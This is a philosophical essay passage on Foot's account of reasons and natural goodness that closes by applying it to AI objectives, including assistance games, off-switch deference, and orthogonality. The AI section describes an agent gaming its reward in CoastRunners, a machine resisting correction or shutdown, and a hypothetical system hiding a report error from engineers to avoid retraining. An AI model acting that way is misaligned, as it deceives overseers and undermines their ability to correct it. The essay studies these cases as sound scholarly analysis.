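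Hooker, whom Parfit supervised, challenged some of Parfit's arguments but did not return to the self-interest theory. He argued that moral requirements give people reasons whatever they now want, and that these reasons are sometimes stronger than reasons of self-interest. He also reluctantly concluded that moral reasons are not always the strongest, a conclusion Foot was happy to accept.

### Whether Parfit's argument touches Foot

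Parfit's argument is a serious problem for the position Foot probably held in 1972. That position was incompletely relative, because it held that indifference could remove a man's reasons to help other people but not his reasons to look after himself.

The argument is weaker against her late view, on which self-interest is one source of reasons among several. When the moralist says that a stranger's pain gives people a reason to help, Foot agrees, so she never has to answer that the pain is not hers. She can therefore tell Clare that reasons carry over from one time to another. When she challenged Voorhoeve to find an idea of practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity, she was targeting the same weakness that Parfit had found.

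Foot's example and Parfit's argument are also stronger together. Someone who accepts Parfit's parallel between prudence and charity could give up both and return to the present-desire theory. Foot's smoker counts against doing so, because it is hard to believe that his future illness gives him no reason to stop. But if indifference to his own future doesn't cancel that reason, a self-interest theorist needs to explain why indifference to other people would cancel his reason to spare them. The explanation from compensation is incomplete, and until someone improves on it, the better conclusion is that other people's suffering gives him some reason too.

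That conclusion is about suffering, and justice may require more than preventing it. As Foot recognised in 1972, stealing from the rich to help the poor can do more good than harm and still be unjust. So even if this argument shows that prudence gives us reason to be charitable, it does not show that prudence gave the farm boy reason to refuse, since his refusal may have saved nobody.

Foot thought a man has reason to look after his own lungs that he does not have to look after a stranger's, and reasons to help his friends that come from their being his friends. Parfit could still ask, as a smaller version of his question, why it should matter so much whose lungs they are. Foot's answer is implicit in her remark that adult human beings would find a "buddy system" very inconvenient, so each of us needs to look after himself. On this answer, a person's own welfare gives him a special reason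 because of how human beings live.

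## Whether being good as a human being can ground reasons

Foot also used facts about how human beings live to explain why the smoker has a reason to stop and why someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it. She thought we can't judge whether someone uses practical reason well without considering what human beings need.

### From armadillos to promises

Foot learned from the philosopher Peter Geach that what counts as good usually depends on the kind of thing being judged, so a good dentist may be a bad brain surgeon. She used to illustrate this by holding up a scrap of paper, asking her audience whether it was good, and offering to pass it round for a closer look. Hacker-Wright, in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, compares the paper with a toaster, which people would have known to test with some bread. Foot thought that when we call someone's choices good or bad, the relevant kind is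 human being.

For her account of living kinds, Foot relied on her former student Michael Thompson. He used the term "natural-historical judgements" for sentences found in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "bobcats breed in the spring". They are general, but they don't describe every member of a kind, or even most. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, quote two biologists who write that all monarch butterflies go through five larval stages, but that over 90 per cent may die as eggs or larvae. These claims are consistent because the first describes how a monarch develops if nothing interrupts it. Similarly, a three-legged armadillo does not refute the judgement that the nine-banded armadillo has four legs, and that judgement lets us tell that the animal is missing a leg.

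Thompson also argued that we can't recognise something as alive without some idea of its kind. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but only self-maintenance in a horse, and we couldn't tell which was happening from a purely chemical description of the dividing cell. So anyone who sees an organism as growing, eating or reproducing already has some idea, perhaps a mistaken one, of how things of that kind live.

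For Foot, a plant or non-human animal that lacks a typical feature of its species is defective when that feature plays a part in how the species maintains itself or reproduces. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but Foot pointed out that a blue tit without one may live exactly as other blue tits do, in which case it has no defect. A peacock with a dull tail is defective, because the tail attracts mates. Foot applied the same test to behaviour, and thought there was something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt.

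Human beings, unlike other animals, "go for what they see as good". A hungry rabbit eats the carrot in front of it, but a woman can ask whether to eat it, and what she does depends on her answer. People find food, bring up children and settle quarrels largely by acting on what they take to be reasons. Foot concluded that we should assess this capacity to act on reasons as we assess any other capacity, by what people need it for.

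Foot used an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to explain why human beings need to keep promises. Anscombe observed that you can make a man fall over by pushing him, but you can't make his hand write a useful letter that way. He might write it if you had authority over him, if you could threaten him, or if he loved you. But few people have such a hold over everyone whose help they need, so human beings depend on being able to bind themselves by giving their word.

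The whole argument goes like this:

1. We judge the capacities of a living thing by the part they play in the life of its kind.
2. Practical reason is one of the capacities by which human beings live.
3. Human beings need to look after their own futures and to rely on one another's promises.
4. So someone whose practical reasoning gives no weight to her future or her promises has a defect of the will.
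5. Someone with this defect is failing to respond to reasons she has.

The last step takes Foot from goodness to reasons, and it is the one her critics most often reject.

### What grounds what

Suppose Maya has promised to feed her neighbour's cat. Her reason to feed it is that she promised, and she need not think about the human species or want to be a good specimen of it. On Foot's view, facts about human life explain why her promise is a reason, but they are not a further reason to feed the cat.

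Foot wrote that the question was whether we have reason to aim at the things a good human being must aim at, such as "good rather than harm to others, or keeping faith", not whether we have reason to aim at being good human beings. Hlobil and Nieswandt build their defence of Foot on this distinction in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*. They interpret her as holding that a fact is a reason for an action if and only if someone who reasoned from the fact to the action would be using practical reason without defect, and that human nature determines which uses are free of defect. The person ought to do the action if the reason is not outweighed and there is no equally strong reason to do something else.

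Foot explicitly denied that morality is good because it helps people survive and reproduce, though some readers have taken her to mean this. She thought that infertility was a defect in a human being but that someone who chooses not to have children need not be choosing badly, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". The farm boy who refused to join the SS gave up both survival and reproduction, and she thought he acted well. Eckert (2025) complains that critics still attribute to Foot a crude naturalism that leaves out the role of reason.

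Foot's view is more believable because it does not equate human good with survival or reproduction, but this also makes it less definite. We know what an oak's roots have to do before we judge whether a particular oak has good ones. To judge human beings in the same way, Foot has to say what human good is, and she never did so as precisely as she did for oaks.

### Objections from biology

Some philosophers of biology think Foot's picture of nature is out of date. On a prominent account, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. William FitzPatrick goes further and argues that the ultimate end of every functional trait is to replicate the organism's genes. Male elephant seals fight over females and sometimes die of their injuries. The fighting spreads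 their genes but does the seals little good, so FitzPatrick concludes that functions do not always serve an organism's welfare.

Foot never said that they did. Moosavi points out in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* that an organism flourishes in Foot's sense if it lives the life characteristic of its kind, and that fighting may well belong to the life of a male elephant seal. But this answer is harder to give about human beings. Moosavi reports that critics of Foot cite research suggesting that natural selection has adapted men to commit rape in some circumstances, and that groups of altruists keep out free-riders partly through hostility to outsiders. Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Foot would not want the wrongness of rape to depend on whether they are right.

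Jay Odenbaugh presents Foot with a dilemma. If she accepts the evolutionary account of function, xenophobia and sexual violence may turn out to have functions in human life. If she rejects it, Odenbaugh thinks, she abandons naturalism for a form of vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special force unknown to physics.

Foot rejected the evolutionary account, and Lockhart and Lott think she could do so without abandoning science. They distinguish what a part does in the life of an organism from how organisms with that part came to exist. William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, and he would have been right even if God had made hearts. Lockhart and Lott find the same kind of claim in a 2023 article in *Cell*, based on cells from pigs, about a protein mesh that supports the membrane of red blood cells. If a disease deformed this mesh in 99 per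 cent of pigs, the article would still be correct, because it describes how the mesh works in a healthy pig.

The example counts against Odenbaugh's assumption that science has room only for the evolutionary notion. But some of Foot's defenders go further and say that biologists must accept Thompson's idea of a life form, since they couldn't identify living things to study without it. Moosavi, in *Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?*, replies that a science can come to do without the ideas it began with. Chemists originally defined organic compounds as those found in living things, but redefined them in terms of carbon after learning to make the same compounds from non-living materials. Moosavi thinks mainstream evolutionary theory similarly stopped relying on the idea of an organism when it redefined evolution as a change in the frequency of genes. She looks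 for support in developmental biology, where researchers still use that idea in their explanations.

Tim Lewens raises a different problem in *Species Natures* (2020). If neither statistics nor evolutionary history determines what is characteristic of a species, it is unclear what does. For example, chimpanzees sometimes kill infants, and naturalists might disagree about whether the killers are defective or this is how chimpanzees live.

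Lockhart and Lott reply that further observation can help to settle such questions. They describe a study of 24 years of records of chimpanzees in the Budongo Forest in Uganda. If the chimpanzees killed infants for meat, one would expect them to eat the whole body and show no preference for victims of one sex. The researchers found most support for the explanation that males kill infants because a mother who stops nursing can conceive again sooner. Lockhart and Lott also allow that a species' characteristic trait may be a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and a million hairs per square inch, so an otter with 900,000 is not defective.

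This is a good answer to Lewens about chimpanzees, but it is awkward for Foot. If infanticide plays a part in the life of male chimpanzees, a male incapable of it may be a defective chimpanzee. Nobody would conclude the same about men, whatever anthropologists observed. So we can't find out what makes a good human being by watching people as primatologists watch chimpanzees. Foot would have agreed, but then the biology supports her less than it may seem to. It suggests that we can evaluate living things in the course of describing them, but we can't learn from it which human choices are good.

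Lewens also suggests that biologists have to think in terms of life forms even though there are none. An embryologist may need to treat one course of development as standard to keep track of the variations. Lockhart and Lott defend the view that life forms are real. Foot needs life forms to be real, because if Lewens is right, someone who calls the smoker's will defective is only comparing it with a standard that people find useful.

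### Good kudzu

Even if living things have natural norms, we may have no reason to care about them. James Lenman's example is kudzu, a vine that has smothered trees and buildings across the American South. A farmer can see that a kudzu vine has excellent roots and still wish they would rot. In Hlobil and Nieswandt's similar example about artefacts, someone says, "All these land mines are defective, and this is how they should be."

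Foot insisted that "good" has the same meaning whether we apply it to roots or to human choices. Her critics can reply that if calling a vine's roots good means only that they meet the standard for vines, then perhaps calling a just person good means only that she meets the standard for human beings. We can then ask why anyone should want to meet that standard.

Foot can reply without claiming that we have reason to admire kudzu. Roots and practical reasoning are each good when they do well what they have to do. For roots, this includes taking in water, and for practical reasoning, it includes treating the right facts as reasons. So we imply something about a person's reasons when we say that she reasons badly about what to do, but not when we call a vine's roots good.

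I think this is right, because hardly anyone would deny that a person who reasons well responds to the reasons she has. But Lenman can still deny that human nature sets the standard for reasoning well. In a 2009 article, "Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness", Sanford Levy accepted that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but argued that it is not an adequate foundation for a traditional list of virtues or for a theory of reasons.

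### The rational wolf

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism", John McDowell illustrated the same doubt by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to hunt together to eat, but this wolf can consider alternatives to what comes naturally, such as hanging back during the hunt and taking a share of the meat afterwards. If we tell it that wolves need to cooperate, it can agree and ask why it should cooperate when the others will catch the prey anyway. McDowell thought that once an animal has reason, the nature of its species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what it does.

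Foot considered a human sceptic who asks why he should do what a good person must do. He may ask what is wrong with breaking promises, and we can tell him how much people depend on them. But Foot thought that if he accepts that breaking his promise would be irrational and still asks why he should keep it, he is asking for a reason to act rationally, and at that point reasons "must a priori have come to an end". She suspected he really means that nothing we have told him has touched his desires.

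Hlobil and Nieswandt develop this reply. The sceptic may be asking for a further reason to keep his promise, besides having made it. But if he always needs a further reason, he will never have enough. Or he may be asking for evidence that his promise is a reason at all. That question is sensible but theoretical, and they see no objection to answering it with facts about human life. They also think it is a mistake to compare human nature with the rules of duelling. A man can ask whether those rules give him any reason to fire back, and decide that duelling is foolish. But they argue that following the standards of practical reasoning is not something anyone can choose to do.

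This answers someone who says, "I know I have conclusive reason to keep my promise, but why should I keep it?" But McDowell's wolf need not concede that it has a reason to hunt. It can accept that wolves as a species need to reason in a certain way and still doubt that this is what reasoning well is in its own case. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that a critic who appeals to a standard of reasoning independent of the life form assumes what Foot denies, and they call the result a stalemate.

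A stalemate shows that Foot's view is coherent, but not that it is true. The present-desire theorist has a rival standard, on which people reason well if they reason effectively about how to get what they want. We have to choose between the two standards by asking which better fits our judgements about particular people. Foot's standard explains why the smoker is foolish and why the second boy should refuse to join the SS, and the rival standard explains neither. So the account of human nature can't replace the argument about the smoker, because that argument is part of the evidence for the account.

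### Knowing human nature and deciding what to do

In *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, Ometto imagines Martian anthropologists who study human beings. The Martians might conclude that human beings keep their promises, in the sense in which wolves hunt in packs. They could be right without being at all inclined to keep promises themselves.

In a 2018 paper, Jennifer Frey raises a possible problem for Foot. Moral judgements are practical, because they are supposed to lead people to act or refrain from acting. Judgements about natural goodness seem only to report facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants, so it's hard to see how they could help anyone decide what to do. Foot might say instead that "promises are to be kept" expresses a commitment to keeping them. The judgement would then be practical, but it would be unclear whether it was still about nature.

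Anselm Müller similarly asks in *Why Should I?* whether the "ought" we apply to plants and animals is the one a person uses in deciding what to do. On his view, as Ometto explains it, Maya decides to feed the cat by thinking, "I promised, so I'll do it," not by reasoning that human beings keep their promises and that she is a human being. Being disposed to think this way is the virtue of fidelity, which is part of being a sound human being. Müller compares newly hatched sea turtles, which need the ocean and instinctively head for it. Likewise, people need promises, and a well-developed human mind recognises them as reasons. The Martian therefore describes from outside the same disposition that Maya expresses when she decides to feed the cat.

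Hacker-Wright thinks that people's ideas about human life play a larger part in their decisions. Drinking a lot of bourbon will seem worthwhile to someone who believes it is best to live fast and die young, but not to someone who values a long and sober life. He holds that we inevitably rely on some view of what makes us good or bad as rational animals, and that in ethics we try to make this view explicit and criticise it. We do seem to rely on such a view in many decisions, but the drinker may have a view only about what is best for *him*, and none about human beings.

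Ometto doubts that Müller has solved the problem, and asks what Maya knows when she knows that promises are to be kept. If she knows that keeping promises is naturally good for human beings, she has only become aware of a tendency that would operate in her anyway, like a turtle that had learned about its own species. If she knows only that she is committed to keeping promises, her knowledge is not about human nature, and a man committed to revenge could know just as much about himself.

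This objection is less serious if someone's reasoning can be good because of something she isn't aware of while she reasons. Hlobil and Nieswandt point out that people can make good inferences in mathematics without being able to prove them valid. Foot did think that human beings can and should understand why there is reason to keep a promise, but she did not think this was difficult. Anyone can ask, "How could we get on without justice?" If Maya has ever wondered about this, she has some idea of how promises matter in human life, even if she isn't thinking about it when she opens the tin. The man committed to revenge may feel just as sure of himself, but he would find it harder to explain why people can't get on without revenge.

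### Whether the account is circular

In Foot's question, "get on" means something more like living well than mere survival, which people have managed for long stretches of history without much justice. But she also thought that living well includes acting justly. So she seems to be saying that we have reason to be just because we need justice to live in a way that includes being just.

Lott accepts that we can't describe human good without relying on some practical wisdom, because human beings characteristically live by practical reason. Moosavi observes that this keeps Foot's account in line with our moral judgements but makes it unclear what is natural about it. She suggests that Foot's naturalism depends on continuity. If the norms for plants and animals are natural, and those for human beings are of the same kind, then moral norms are natural too. To complete this argument, Moosavi says,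 Foot's defenders must show that practical reason depends on the human form of life, and not just on being a rational agent.

Foot can be read in two ways here, and the charge of circularity is much more damaging to one of them. On the first reading, human needs explain which reasons are good. As Müller summarises it, good reasons are the ones people have to act on if a human society is to get on well. Anscombe's remarks about promising fit this reading, because we can see, without first assuming that promises give reasons, how hard it is to get other people to do things. So does the fact that people live long enough to die at fifty from damage they did to their lungs at twenty.

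On the other reading, the explanation lies in the nature of practical reason. Human beings live by acting on reasons, so a good human life is one spent acting on good reasons. This fits the farm boy, who acted on a very good reason and died for it, but it does not explain why what he knew about the SS was a reason to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if Foot appealed only to rationality, her view would risk being reduced to the empty standard of acting according to "right reason". It therefore interprets her as holding that human reasoning must take account of human needs.

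We can test the readings by imagining creatures with different needs. Creatures as rational as we are, but whose bodies automatically did whatever they had agreed to do, would not need the virtue of fidelity, since keeping an agreement would not be up to them. Similarly, Foot's imaginary beings who have "buddies" to look after them would not need prudence. If reasons change when needs change, then needs partly explain reasons. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept this consequence. They say that a slightly different species might have evolved with different standards of practical reasoning, but that we can't escape ours, because each of us is essentially human.

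Some circularity remains on this reading, because we still have to decide what counts as a society getting on *well*. Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, objects that some of Foot's defenders base their claims about human nature on moral norms they don't justify. Jordan proposes that we justify such claims by how well they fit with our other beliefs. Jordan's 2026 book, *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics*, defends the idea that moral norms are natural norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends the book as an overview of the controversy.

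A circle of this kind can be useful. Doctors had to start with some idea of who was healthy, but they revised it as they learned more about the body. Similarly, someone who thinks that a good child is a silent child might change his mind after learning what children need. Hlobil and Nieswandt expect empirical research to help us revise our idea of human goodness in this way, but only to a limited extent, because people need a decent moral upbringing before they can use it well. Jeffrey's *Being and Becoming Good* (2026) draws on empirical evidence and disability ethics to argue that there is no single ideal of human goodness that everyone should aim for. If so, we should expect good human lives to vary more than armadillos' legs do.

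Coherence alone won't show what is wrong with the boy who joins the SS. He may have a coherent picture of human life as a struggle between races. Many of his beliefs about race are false, and we can tell him so. But suppose he gave them up and still did not care what happened to the victims. Foot would say that human beings need to care about such things, and that a society that murders some of its members is not getting on well. This may be true, but it seems an odd explanation of why the victims' suffering is a reason for him to refuse to join.

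We can imagine rational creatures who live alone and need nothing from one another. One of them comes across another and could torture it for fun. If reasons depend on what creatures of a kind need, and these creatures have no need to respond to one another's pain, then the victim's pain gives the torturer no reason not to. Most people would find that as hard to believe as that the smoker has no reason to stop smoking. Foot could say that her theory is only about human beings, who do need one another. But if the pain would be a reason even for creatures who don't, our needs are probably not what makes it a reason for us.

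## What follows for artificial systems that pursue objectives

Engineers can build something rather like the imaginary creatures who need nothing from one another. A computer program that pursues an objective does not get hungry or depend on anyone's promises, yet it can make plans that help or harm people. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether such a system should act only on its current objective. Their arguments often resemble Foot's, although most do not mention her.

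### Russell's two models

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls the usual approach to AI the standard model. On this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system receives numerical rewards for some results and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Russell traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, though Aristotle may not have meant quite that.

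People seldom manage to specify everything they want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going in circles to collect points, without ever finishing the race. A more capable machine might also stop people from correcting it, because it could not achieve its objective if it were switched off. Russell stresses that this danger can come from objectives "that we ourselves have inserted", even if machines never acquire aims of their own.

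Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists his three principles, which are that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, that it does not know at first what they are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Researchers study this as an "assistance game", in which a person and a robot share one measure of success but only the person knows what it is.

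Suppose a robot is considering selling its owner's old car. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would welcome the sale, making it worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, making it worth −20. If it sells without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it proposes the sale and lets her switch it off when she disagrees, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it does best to let her decide.

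If the robot were certain that she wanted the sale, it would gain nothing by letting her decide. If it were 99 per cent sure, and she made the wrong decision one time in twenty, it would do better to sell without asking (an expected value of 9.7, against about 9.4 for asking). So its willingness to defer depends on how unsure it is and how reliable she is.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. If some human values can't be measured against each other, as Isaiah Berlin held, there is no such scale for the robot to discover. Foot's late view gives this objection some support, since she recognised several kinds of reasons and offered no formula for weighing them.

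More importantly here, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes, like the standard version of these games, that the human knows the objective and the robot has to learn it. Foot's smoker knows what he wants, so a robot that learned his preferences exactly would help him smoke, for example by finding him cheaper cigarettes, even though smoking harms him.

### Ebenezer and Sherlock

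In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), the philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks call Russell's alternative an improvement but think it is still too instrumental, because his machine decides which ends to pursue only by considering what people want. They think a machine should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. In their view, a machine that pursued a pointless end very efficiently would not really be intelligent, even if people wanted that end.

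In a companion paper in *Human-Centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) compare two assistants. One relies on an economic model of rationality, in which people have stable, coherent preferences among the lives they might lead and try to satisfy them. The other relies on a model inspired by Aristotle, in which rationality includes choosing good ends. This second assistant interprets people's behaviour on the assumption that they are trying to achieve what is good for them.

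Ebenezer cares only about money. He works tirelessly and neglects his relationships and other interests, and his behaviour is consistent with his preferences. The economic assistant would check that he was not confused about what he wanted and then help him get richer. The Aristotelian assistant would take his true end to be the right amount of money, handled in the right way, as part of a good life, so it would not help him sacrifice everything else for money.

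Sherlock is a drug addict who judges that he should stop but voluntarily keeps using. The economic assistant has to decide what he really prefers. It might accept his judgement and help him stop, or it might conclude from his behaviour that he prefers the drug and help him come to terms with that. The Aristotelian assistant would treat his considered judgement as the guide to his end and see his drug use as weakness of will, so it would help him regain control.

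A defender of the economic model could say that Sherlock has a second-order preference not to want the drug. Sparks and Wright reply that the model gives no reason to put this preference first. The assistant could remove the conflict just as well by helping Sherlock stop minding his addiction.

The reply is fair, but Sherlock is not a good test of whether an assistant needs a view about which ends are good. If the assistant acted on what he would want after thinking clearly, as the informed-desire theory suggests, it would probably help him stop. Ebenezer is more like Foot's smoker, because he might want the same things however clearly he thought. But he is a less convincing example than the smoker. Few people would hesitate to call a man foolish for giving up his health for a mild pleasure, but many would hesitate to say the same of Ebenezer if he neglected everything for the cello instead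 of money.

Gabriel considers a series of targets for AI. He objects to relying on people's actual or informed preferences because even a well-informed person may want what harms him, an objection familiar from the debate about Foot. Gabriel notes that some philosophers think rationality rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. He does not rely on this view, because people disagree so much about which ends rationality allows.

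Gabriel finds more agreement about the main elements of well-being, such as health, security and relationships, and thinks that an AI system that served these interests would not help people harm themselves. But stealing may be in someone's interest even if they have no right to do it. Gabriel therefore looks for moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

### The charge of paternalism

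An assistant that judges people's ends may seem insufferable. Sparks and Wright describe a philanthropist, Carnegie, who gives generously but hates parting with his money. Their Aristotelian assistant might try to help him enjoy giving, and they acknowledge that this could seem meddlesome.

They answer first that the assistant has two separate tasks: working out what a person is trying to do, and then deciding how far to help. Ebenezer could have complete authority over how the assistant interprets his aims without having complete authority over what it does for him. Russell accepts something similar, since he does not want machines so loyal that they would help their owners harm other people.

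Sparks and Wright also argue that a machine would have to learn about the human good from people. They think that only a compassionate person knows exactly how to help someone in need, and that part of this knowledge lies in feelings machines lack. So the assistant could never just ignore what people do and believe, even people who often act foolishly.

They concede that this does not fully answer the charge. Ebenezer may have a right to make his own mistakes, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good. They also allow that a thinner view, such as John Stuart Mill's, might be enough, with the assistant deferring to people's choices unless those choices would harm others. But that assistant would still help the smoker, so the thinner view does not address the kind of case that made an account of the person's good seem necessary.

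A better answer is that a person's having a reason to stop does not entitle others to interfere. A friend may think the smoker foolish and still leave the decision to him. An assistant could likewise tell him about lung cancer and then order the cigarettes if he insisted. The economic assistant would have no reason to mention the risk once it was sure that he knew about it and did not care.

Control is a harder problem. The robot with the car deferred because its owner was a fairly reliable guide to what she wanted. People are often less reliable about what is good for them, so a robot that aimed at their good would gain less by deferring to them. Wright and Sparks think that responding to normative reasons would explain why a machine should remain uncertain about people's ends. Perhaps it would, but a machine can be uncertain what is good for someone and still doubt that she is the best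 person to ask.

### Promoting honesty honestly

Grietzer (2026) proposes, more radically, in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, that rational people don't have goals and rational AI systems shouldn't either. By a goal he means a final result that justifies whatever brings it about. He thinks people act rationally by taking part in practices such as mathematics and friendship. A mathematician wants mathematics to flourish, but she promotes it by doing good mathematics, not by bribing or threatening her colleagues. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly", which he also applies to qualities such as kindness and honesty.

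The formula is meant to avoid two dangers. If a system's goal were to maximise its own honesty over time, it might deceive its engineers to stop them from making it less honest. If it had only a rule against lying, it might find ways round the rule. Grietzer suggests that the system should instead choose the act with the highest total of two scores:

value of an act = score for its own honesty + score for the expected honesty of the system's later acts

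Suppose the first score runs from 0 to 10. Let the second be 3F/(F + 100), where F is the total honesty the system expects from its later acts. The second score approaches 3 as F grows but never reaches it. Now suppose the system finds a mistake in a report it wrote for its engineers.

| Option | Honesty now | F | Score for later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a full technical account of the mistake | 9 | 50 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
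| Gives a simplified account, which leads the engineers to set up regular checks | 8 | 500 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Hides the mistake, so that they will not retrain it to be less honest | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

A system that simply maximised its total honesty would hide the mistake. A system following Grietzer's rule would choose the second option, because that option gives up a little honesty now for a large improvement later. It would never give up more than 3 points of honesty now, however much it expected to gain.

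Much depends on how the designers set the scores. Suppose every available act is fairly dishonest, and the best scores only 2. If a monstrous lie scores 0, the prospect of later honesty could lead the system to choose the lie. The designers could prevent this by scoring monstrous lies far below 0, but they would first have to judge how bad such lies are.

The rule also works well only if there are usually acts that are both very honest and good at promoting honesty. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition, and he thinks many practices meet it in ordinary circumstances. He allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire who promises 100 billion dollars to mathematics if a famous mathematician does some long division by hand.

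Grietzer is less sure which actions count as part of a practice. An AI mathematician seems to be doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, but it is unclear whether it still is when it harvests the Earth for computing power. He also imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that harvests the Earth to become a better therapist for one couple. He hopes that virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply to everything an agent does, would rule out such actions. He describes what training such a system would require but reports no experiments.

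Grietzer's proposal resembles the idea that an act can be part of an end instead of causing it, and neither determines which ends to adopt. People who carry on a feud promote revenge vengefully, and each killing reliably leads to more. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. To explain why a system should promote kindness and not revenge, we have to say what is good about kindness.

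### Whether intelligence fits any goal

Wright and Sparks's claim that a machine with pointless ends is not really intelligent conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom imagined a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

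Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the thesis against two objections. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligent machine should be able to as well. Dung accepts that the machine might be able to reconsider its goal, and might even write the best papers on ethics, but denies that it would therefore care about its conclusions. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change it.

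People do change their final goals. Dung replies that an AI system's goal may be more like our drive to breathe, which we don't revise, or that humans and machines may differ in this respect.

The other objection, from Olle Häggström, combines three views: objective moral truths exist, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligent machine would presumably know the moral truths, and so would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first view, and about 41 per cent the third.

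Dung answers that the third view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, defenders of this view would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting".

The same reply applies to *Against Coercion* (2026), which compares morality with mathematics. A correct proof leads human beings, machines and extraterrestrials to the same result. The paper argues that if there are objective moral values, an AI system that is a genuine moral agent will likewise align with them, whatever its designers want. But someone can accept a proof without acting on it. If "a genuine moral agent" means one that acts on moral truths, the claim is true by definition and gives no assurance that a clever machine will be such an agent.

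Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose the reward and a system can become very good at collecting almost any reward, including points in a video game. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks whatever its reward. If it could not, there would be some limits on the goals a highly capable machine could have.

Foot could accept the orthogonality thesis. Someone who joins the SS without a qualm may be very intelligent, and she did not think recognising a reason guarantees acting on it. She thought practical rationality was wisdom, which includes knowing the worth of different ends. So the thesis does not show that the paperclip machine is wise, or that it has reason to make paperclips. Wright and Sparks would do better to call it intelligent but not wise, since a machine that can outwit everyone is just as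 dangerous whatever we call it.

### How much of this comes from Foot

Sparks and Wright take their model of rationality from Aristotle, and mention the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre only in a footnote. Grietzer takes his idea of a practice from MacIntyre and associates his approach with Foot's former student Michael Thompson. Groff and Symons (2023) use Aristotle's practically wise person as a test of whether machines could make moral judgements. Neither Sparks and Wright nor Grietzer draws on Foot. Gabriel comes closest, because he cites a volume of Quinn's papers that Foot edited for the point that counting grass is worthless.

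Foot's argument would need some changes to apply to machines. Her smoker neglects his future, but a machine that acts only on its present objective need not be short-sighted, because that objective can cover the whole future. The paperclip machine, for example, might plan for its future more carefully than any human has. Engineers who use reinforcement learning often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which works like Clare's fading concern for her health. If the factor is 0.99 a year, a harm of 100 in twenty years still counts as about 82, and if it is 1, the harm counts in full.

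The paperclip machine is more like Quinn's man with the radios, particularly the version who organises his whole life around turning them on. The agent that went round in circles in CoastRunners is too. The form of Foot's argument carries over. We are sure that turning the world into paperclips would be terrible, and if a theory implies that the machine has every reason to do it, we may reject the theory.

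Foot's inference from acting badly to neglecting a reason is open to dispute even for human beings, and it is harder to apply to a machine. When we call the smoker foolish, we are criticising his decision, but when we say that something has gone badly wrong with the paperclip machine, we may only be criticising the people who gave it that objective. A land mine is terrible too, but nobody thinks it is neglecting a reason not to explode. Before applying the inference to a machine, we would have to show that the machine can have reasons at all.

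### Whether a machine has a good

Foot's explanation of why people have reasons is even harder to extend to machines. In *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, Schwartz (2017) writes that, on Foot's account, only living organisms and their parts, characteristics and operations can have natural goodness.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains the difference with an example of Aristotle's. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas people give a bed its purpose. Fourie thinks people likewise give AI systems their ends by designing, training and deploying them. These ends may conflict. For example, a company might train a system to be cautious, and a customer might then use it to take risks.

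We can call a translation program good of its kind, as we can a toaster. But that standard comes from what people want the program for, and does not show that anything would be good for the program itself. Moosavi argues in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?* (2023) that we have no reason to expect machines to acquire a good of their own. We may preserve the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty, not as a means to anything else, but being preserved is not good for the painting. Moosavi finds nothing in machine learning, the feature that lets AI systems improve, that brings them closer than ordinary artefacts to having a good.

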